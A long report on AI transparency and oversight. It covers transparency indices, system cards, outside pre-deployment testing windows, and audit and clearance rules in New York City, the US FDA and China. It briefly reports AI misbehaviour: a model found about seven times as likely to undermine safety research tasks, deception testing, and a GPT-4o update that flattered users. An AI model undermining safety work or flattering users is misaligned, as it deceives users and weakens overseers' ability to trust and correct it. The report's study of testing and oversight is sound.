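Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers had changed most of the indicators. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

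Anthropic and Mistral also stopped sending reports, so the researchers had to rely mainly on public information. The average score of the seven companies that reported in both years fell by only about 2 points, although five of them scored lower.

Some companies did become less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Part of Mistral's drop in score reflects a change of business strategy, from a main model with public weights in 2024 to one without them in 2025. The index is good evidence about individual companies, but it does not show that the whole industry became 17 points less transparent.

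### The reasons companies give for withholding information

When companies explained their missing answers, they mostly cited a need for secrecy. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures on training computation, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. These explanations fit the economic models in which companies stay silent because disclosure helps rivals. A company could also cite secrecy to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders have no easy way to tell which reason applies.

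Companies cited lack of time less often. They had four weeks to write their reports and could ask for two more. One company that declined said its team was too busy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to send a report, down from 74% the year before.

The companies' choices about what to test and publish suggest that time is not the main obstacle. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. A high score on an ability test helps sell a model, while Wan and colleagues point out that a bad result on a risk test could increase a company's legal liability. All 13 published a log of changes to their models, but six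 had no published rules for numbering and retiring versions. Customers need those rules to know what they are using.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and still sell its models. But the same may not be true of the largest developers. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million in total, and a company that has spent far more on its main model has more to lose if rivals copy it.

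Signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored 11 points higher on average than other companies, but the gap shrinks to about 4 points without IBM. Wan and colleagues think the Code was too new to have affected the 2025 scores. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code.

The index lags behind model releases. Companies chose their main model as of May 2025, but the results came out in December. By then OpenAI had replaced o3, the model in the index, with GPT-5, and Anthropic had released four newer models after Claude 4. A yearly index can track a company's habits, but customers can seldom use it to judge the model they are about to buy.

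### Documentation of AI agents and of effects on society

Products built on top of models have less documentation than the models themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. It records 45 facts about each agent as of 31 December 2025, using public sources and corrections from the companies. Eight of these facts concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

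Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Nine agents came with published capability scores. Business tools had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

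An agent with an empty entry may still have been tested. The researchers ran no tests themselves and counted only information specific to the agent, so a product built on a well-documented model could still have many gaps. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

Still, the gaps matter, because tools and instructions can make an agent dangerous in ways that tests of the underlying model would not reveal. Almost all the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often under another company's brand. In those cases the agent's seller cannot inspect the model, and the model's developer cannot foresee every use of it. Either company can change its part quickly, and neither has to document the combination unless a law or a customer requires it.

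Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what the public learns about models once they are in use. The Partnership, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and graded their progress since 2025 on four practices. The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models, and moderate progress in researching effects on society, reporting incidents and misuse, and publishing user feedback. The rest of the field had made only limited progress in reporting incidents and misuse.

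According to the Partnership, the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the frequency of most other misuse is unknown. The Partnership also notes that recent laws and voluntary commitments favour private disclosure, such as reports to regulators. This protects trade secrets but gives customers and researchers no new information. The grades are broad judgements, so they do not measure how much more any one company disclosed.

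### How much a long system card tells its readers

Counting disclosures cannot show whether a document presents its findings fairly. Simula compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The comparison found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, and it also examined how the company presented bad news.

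The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card, but Simula objected that it appeared beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A yes-or-no index would award the same point whether a bad result appeared on the first page or deep inside a long document.

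Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors' models. Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions during training, which inflates its scores. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination that its earlier cards contained.

Simula also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. This appears to be the safeguard that Anthropic changed within days, updating its description in the revised card. If so, part of the criticism soon applied only to an old version, which is a risk for anyone reviewing products that change this fast.

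### Disclosed testing windows, 2023 to 2026

Outside evaluators can begin testing only when the developer gives them a near-final version of the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), a newsletter post, lists the testing windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed. The author used an AI model for the research, checked and corrected some of the results, and advises readers to verify them in the original documents. Most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report. The working days in the table are approximate conversions.

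| Model and release date | Outside tester | Disclosed time before release | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual experts | Up to about 2.5 months | Up to 50 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
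| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
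| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio works on biological threats.

None of the listed evaluations since September 2024 lasted the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example. For seven of the ten releases in that period, testers had six working days or fewer. This did not necessarily breach the Code, which took effect only in August 2025 and allows shorter periods than its example. The company's own staff may have tested for longer.

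The longest testing window depends on how one counts. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the launch on 7 August, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. Its report gives the length of the evaluation as three weeks. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which could both describe the same 15 working days.

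The earliest entries measure something different. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the start of recruitment, and nobody has said how long each expert had the model. For GPT-4o, different people tested different versions at different stages. The table therefore does not prove that testing time shrank from months to days. It shows no clear trend from late 2024, when the entries become more comparable.

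Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case in which a lack of time left the public with less information. The UK institute had three working days to test it. Apollo Research received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed to develop further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without that assessment. It disclosed in the system card that Apollo had reached no formal conclusion, which is more useful to readers than a confident result from a rushed test.

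The evaluators' task also affects how much time they need. According to the list, 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems" under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. A team that already has a set of biology questions can test a new model with them in a few days. If the model has a new ability, or the old tests no longer give a clear result, the team must first design new tests.

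More models now need this slower work. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong forum post reviewing that system card, notes that the models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. Anthropic therefore adds expert attacks, simulated crises and trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. The reviewer trusts Anthropic to judge the results responsibly, but thinks such personal judgement would be a poor basis for regulation.

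### Which windows stay out of the count

The table includes only disclosed testing windows. In the 2025 transparency index, only five of 13 companies named the outsiders they had hired to test for risks. The table has no entries for Meta, xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so it describes some of the more open companies.

The unreported testing windows could be longer or shorter than the ones in the table. A company might not want to publish an embarrassingly short window. But evaluators have a reason to mention a short window, because it explains the limits of their results, and they may not think one that gave them enough time is worth reporting.

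The list also ends in April 2026, but outside testing continued after that. For example, METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with one of its own risk assessments. Such agreement is more convincing if the testers had enough time to find evidence against the assessment.

Future counts would be more reliable if system cards gave the date each tester received the model, the date the results were due and the number of working days the tester spent on it. The cards could also state whether the tested version was the one released. Developers already have this information, so publishing it would not delay a release.

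### Late and missing documents

Developers sometimes publish a model's documentation after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

OpenAI had a similar gap with Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the agent on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan, and published the system card on 25 February, when it opened the agent to cheaper plans. OpenAI stated in the card that it had done its safety testing before the first launch.

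OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some safety scores on a web page.

In the first two cases, the companies said they had tested before launch, so only the public document was late. Until it came out, users had a powerful tool without a full account of its known weaknesses. If a law had required the card first, the launches might have been delayed by up to three weeks, or by less if the deadline had led the companies to start writing sooner or write a shorter card.

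These gaps broke no transparency law, because neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied yet. Today SB 53 would require a report by launch for a new frontier model. The EU Code's longest extension for a full Model Report is 15 business days, slightly shorter than either gap. The dispute over GPT-4.1 could recur under both systems, because the developer decides first which models the strictest duties cover.

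### More releases and shorter updates

Developers released models more often in 2026. Anthropic's releases are the easiest to count because it gives each version a number. In 2025 it released models six times between 24 February and 24 November, an average of once every 55 days. In 2026 it made at least eight releases between 5 February and mid-November: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together, and Fable 5.2. That is an average of one every 40 days or less.

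Competitors were moving quickly too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported on 13 November that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon had led the ranking for about two weeks.

A testing period of 20 business days lasts 28 calendar days, about half of Anthropic's average interval between releases in 2025 and 70% of it in 2026. Testing still fits within the interval, but leaves less time for repairs. If testers find a serious fault on the last day and the developer needs two weeks to fix it, the whole process takes 42 days, longer than the 2026 average interval. The company then has to postpone the launch, release the model with the fault or skip to the next version.

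Frequent releases also tire the people who read the documents. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the June 2026 system card, opens a section with the heading "Another Week Another Giant System Card". The reviewer had already worked through similar documents for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and decided to skim whatever had changed little. This is sensible, but readers who do the same can miss a safeguard that has become weaker.

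OpenAI has responded by publishing addenda, which are short supplements to existing cards. In autumn 2026, *Deployment safety*, the company's page of safety documents, showed eight recent entries, four of which were updates or addenda. Two concerned changes to the model GPT-6 Luna in October, and another added a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to the card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to explain the limitations of smaller updates, and the addenda are a practical way to do so.

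If an addendum describes only what changed since the last version, OpenAI can publish it quickly, and a customer who knows the original card can see what is new. But a new customer trying to understand GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, may need the card for a model with a different name and must work out which of the old test results still apply. After several addenda, there may be no single document that fully describes the current product.

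Software companies solved a similar problem by publishing a list of changes and complete, current instructions. An AI developer could do the same by keeping one up-to-date card for each model and labeling every test result with the version tested. Software could compile much of this from the developer's records, though someone would still have to decide whether an old result holds for the new version.

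### Commercial pressure and harm

Short testing windows are some evidence of commercial pressure. Anthropic described the testing arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", which suggests the testers had to fit their work around the launch. Charnock and colleagues write that short evaluations benefit developers by making release deadlines easier to meet and occupying fewer employees.

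A more innocent explanation may be that companies give testers less time with smaller changes, as some experts recommend. Most of the shortest windows were for models that improved on an earlier version, such as GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, while testers had three weeks with GPT-5, which OpenAI presented as a new generation. But o1-preview does not fit this pattern, because METR had it for six days even though it was the first of OpenAI's models to reason at length before answering.

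To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know when the developer finished the version it gave to testers, when it chose the launch date and whether the testers asked for more time. If a company had a finished model for a month and gave outsiders access for only the last three days, the training schedule could not be the reason for the short test. System cards rarely contain these dates.

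The length of a testing window is an even poorer guide to harm. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons will not notice that it gives poor financial advice, however long the test lasts. Testing before launch also cannot catch faults introduced later. Experts had up to ten weeks with GPT-4o before its release, but the update that made it flatter users came almost a year afterwards. If developers allow more time to test their most dangerous models, those models may still cause more harm, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that longer tests lead to more harm.

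The ten releases in the table since September 2024 are also far too few to show whether short testing windows lead to more serious incidents. Suppose 2% of models with long testing windows cause a serious incident, and short windows double the rate to 4%. Researchers would need more than 1,100 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. A study of less serious faults would need fewer releases because those faults are more common, but developers would first have to report them in a comparable way. The Partnership on AI found that the public does not yet know how often most harms occur.

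## Compliance records of audit and clearance rules already in force

Most laws written for large AI models are too new to show how companies behave under them. Three other sets of rules have been in force long enough to have compliance records, and each requires a check at a different point. New York City requires a yearly audit of software that helps employers choose staff. In the United States, most AI medical devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. China requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before the public can use them.

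| Regime | Who must act | Check before first use | What triggers the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Employer | Independent bias audit | A year has passed since the last audit |
| United States, medical devices | Manufacturer | FDA review of the evidence | A significant change outside an approved plan |
| China, generative AI services | Service provider | Self-assessment, official review and registration | An important update, after which the provider repeats its own assessment |

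### How New York's bias audit works

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning or statistics to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) didn't begin enforcing it until 5 July, after two rounds of draft rules.

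According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), an employer must complete a bias audit within the year before it uses a tool, so a tool it has never used must be audited before deployment. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants. The employer has these duties even though most employers rent the software from a vendor, which trains and updates it.

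The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men (50%) and 66 of the women (44%). The impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.88 for women. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

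Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although a rejected applicant might then cite the figure in a discrimination case.

The ratio can mislead when applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose 30 more women applied in the example without stating their sex. If the software rejected them all, counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 66 out of 180 and their impact ratio to 0.73. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.07.

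*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the audits published by employers, vendors and auditors. Some demographic information was missing in 83% of them. In audits that gave the number of people with missing details, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it puts all the people with missing details in one group. Dividing them among the groups in proportion to the applicants whose details were known lowered the share to 28%.

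### Few employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report the results:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
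| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ in other parts of the job market. The students could also have missed documents. Those who found no audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages. Emails to the employers turned up two more audits.

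The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software. Others may send the notice only to people who apply, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Most importantly, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. It covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which under the city's rules means, for example, that the software's score counts for more than any other factor. If two banks rent the same program, and one ranks applicants mainly by its score while the other gives the score and an interview equal weight, only the first needs an audit. A job seeker cannot tell how either bank weighs the score.

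Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues found more audits in a longer search, but still not many. They spent hundreds of hours looking between July 2023 and November 2024, and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of this software may fall outside the law.

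Employers also have a financial reason to hide a bad result. A single violation costs $547,500 a year at the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, but Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

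The published results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8, while auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two sets of results differ less than these figures suggest, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

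### Access to data delayed the audits

Software can do most of the arithmetic. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to automate the required tests, but they still list the reliability of the data among the main difficulties.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law does not require the vendor to hand them over. Vendors worried about trade secrets and personal data, and confidentiality agreements blocked some requests. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. These disputes lengthened audits, though the interviews do not show by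 how many days. The city caused further delay by changing its formula for scoring tools from the average to the median while it was still writing the rules.

The rules left auditors much freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they do not specify how an auditor should gain access to the software or interpret the evidence, and that they let the auditor omit data from certain periods if the report discloses this. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could very easily choose records that would give excellent results. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split.

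The interviewees also disagreed about whether an independent auditor could advise a client on fixing its software. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of these practices were, but they show that audits under the same law could differ greatly in quality.

### What changed between one audit and the next

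The annual deadline depends only on the date of the last audit, regardless of how the vendor has changed the software since, so the vendor can update it as often as it likes. If a vendor retrains its model every month and an employer commissions an audit each January, applicants in December face a model 11 versions newer than the audited one, and the employer still complies.

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find out how much the tools had changed. They found 2024 follow-ups for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The reports gave no version numbers, so the researchers could not tell whether a different impact ratio came from a new model, a new group of applicants or a different choice of data. Some follow-ups appeared to cover the same period as the original. Some employers and auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could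 still see the earlier results.

Even the first audit may not describe the employer's own use of the software. The rules let auditors pool records from several employers, even though one employer may advance applicants who score above 60 and another only those above 80. If real records are too few, the auditor may use test data. About 16% of the reports did so, and at least one used randomly generated scores, from which applicants can learn nothing about how the software would treat them.

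The missing follow-up reports suggest that employers let compliance lapse more than they slowed deployment, but an employer with no second report may have stopped using the tool. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so for its applicants there, the law removed the software instead of making it more transparent.

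### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". City staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

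The city relied mainly on complaints, but its system for handling them worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's information line to report a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of the violation. The department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year, so the main protection against outdated results depended on employers complying voluntarily.

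It is unclear how much the law itself is to blame. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law did allow such investigations and that the department rarely made them. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but here they are reporting the Comptroller's finding.

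The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the annual renewals. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. If more employers publish audits in 2027, that would suggest the low numbers of the early years came more from weak enforcement than from a flaw in annual audits.

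### When a medical device needs new clearance

American medical-device law places the duty on the manufacturer and requires a review of the product before it can be sold. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the "de novo" process, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

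After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. Suppose a program highlights possible bleeding in brain scans. The manufacturer can usually fix a security hole without asking the FDA, since the fix does not alter how the program reads a scan. Retraining the model on 50,000 new scans could change which patients it flags, so it may well need a new clearance. Using the program to look for tumours as well would certainly need one, because that is a new purpose.

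The manufacturer initially decides whether a change is significant and must record its reasons, which FDA inspectors can later dispute. New York's employers have similar freedom to decide whether the law covers them. But the FDA publishes a database of the devices it has authorised, so a hospital can look up a product before buying it. If a diagnostic program is missing, the hospital has good reason to ask why.

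This system suits a device that stays the same for years better than a model that could improve every month, because each significant improvement may have to wait for a review that takes months. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to save up improvements for one large submission. Researchers have studied the burden that such delays place on innovators.

### A change control plan, step by step

A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid these repeated reviews. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024, and manufacturers can use a plan after any of the three kinds of authorisation. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found few differences from the draft, except that the guidance now covers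 all AI-enabled software functions, not just machine learning. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the brain-scan program, the manufacturer might proceed as follows:

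1. **Describe the changes.** The manufacturer lists what it wants to alter. It might plan to retrain the model twice a year and to support scanners from two more companies. The purpose of the program stays the same.
2. **Set out the method.** The manufacturer explains where the new scans will come from, how it will keep test scans out of the training data, and what result each new version must achieve. For example, a version might have to detect at least 92% of bleeds in 1,000 test scans and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients. This part also covers how hospitals will receive the update and learn what has changed.
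3. **Assess the impact.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Better detection on new scanners could come with worse detection on old ones, so the manufacturer might decide to report the results for each type separately.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission and records the results in its files. The plan does not permit the release of a version that detects only 90% of bleeds. A change the plan does not describe, such as looking for tumours, goes through the ordinary process. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to changes a provider planned in its first assessment.

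Under such a plan, the FDA does most of its review once, and the manufacturer tests each later version against a fixed standard. The same approach could suit a commercial chatbot whose developer makes similar updates many times a year. It would work less well for a new flagship model, because nobody can set a passing standard for an ability they have not anticipated.

There is little experience with these plans so far. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries by July 2025, but only a small minority had a plan. Most of the devices predate the guidance, and manufacturers must file a new submission to add a plan to an existing device. The list omits improvements that manufacturers postponed or abandoned, so its growth shows that clearance is compatible with a busy market, but not whether it slows updates.

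### What cleared devices disclose, and how often they fail

Buyers can learn very little about a medical device that has passed a thorough review. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 points, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy of the model. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. It rose by about 0.9 points after the FDA published voluntary principles of good practice in 2021. The guidance seems to have helped a little, although other things also changed in those years.

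*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023. About 47% of the devices' summaries did not describe the study design, and more than 95% gave no patient demographics. A hospital with many elderly patients would often be unable to tell from a summary whether anyone had tested the device on people of that age.

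Both studies scored only publicly available information. FDA reviewers see a much longer confidential file, so a low score does not mean the manufacturer skipped the tests. Everyone else has to trust the agency's decision, as they would with the confidential audits proposed for the largest AI models.

Recalls give some idea of how often that decision turns out badly. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (about 6%) had 182 recalls between them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Lin and colleagues found that 5.8% of the devices in their sample had been recalled.

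A software recall often means that the manufacturer sends out a corrected version rather than withdrawing the product. The early recalls are still worrying, because a fault that appears within a year was either present during the review or introduced by an update soon afterwards. The published figures do not separate these two cases. If most of the faults were present from the start, the remedy would be better testing before clearance. If updates caused them, manufacturers would need stricter checks on later versions, which a change control plan could provide.

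Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on real patients or their data. This is some evidence that more testing prevents faults. But the devices with and without such tests differ in other ways, including their purpose and the size of their manufacturer, so the comparison cannot show how many recalls a longer test would have prevented.

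### What Chinese developers have to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a safety assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public. A company does not have to register a model until it offers it to people in mainland China, so its researchers can work on the next version freely.

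The company first applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It submits a report on its own safety assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials may also test the service. The application then goes to the national office for a final decision.

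*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and try a random sample of at least 1,000 on its model. The model must answer 90% of the sample acceptably. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

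These numerical targets are easier to build into a release process than the EU Code's open question of whether a risk is acceptable. Once a company has written its test questions, software can run them overnight on every new version. But the tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them all and still be good at breaking into computers.

### Registration and the pace of Chinese releases

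By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed registration, 238 of them in that year. The total had passed 600 by November 2025. A simpler local procedure covers apps that use another company's registered model, and about 300 apps had gone through it by then. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, so outsiders can check whether a chatbot is registered, much as American hospitals can look up medical devices.

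Waiting times are harder to establish because the lists show when a service completed registration but not when the company applied. They also omit companies that gave up. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, five and a half months later. The rules were not yet in force for most of that time, so Baidu was partly waiting for a procedure to exist. In July 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months.

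Chinese developers would have found it very difficult to release models as quickly as they did if every version had required a wait of several months. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, only 25 days later, and offered both in its public chatbot. It also made frequent releases under its alias "deepseek-chat".

The most likely explanation is that registration covers the service, not each version of the model. Under the 2024 document, companies must repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but they don't have to wait for a new official decision. Registration therefore delays a company's first public service much more than its later models. It shares a weakness with New York's annual audit, because the version examined may have been replaced long ago, though a Chinese company must at least test the new one.

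New companies wait months to register, while many smaller ones have skipped the procedure. In June 2025 the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 offending products, including apps, AI agents and small programs that run inside other apps. Unregistered services were one of the campaign's targets, but the announcement did not break down the total by whether products had failed to register or had broken other rules.

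## Estimates of what compliance costs and how far it slows products

Compliance records seldom state what a company spent to comply. The European Commission ordered a forecast of what the planned EU AI Act would cost, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), and many of the figures in public debate about the law come from it. The researchers finished the study in April 2021, before the law had a final text, so they estimated the cost of five requirements from an earlier policy paper.

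### How the forecast built its figures

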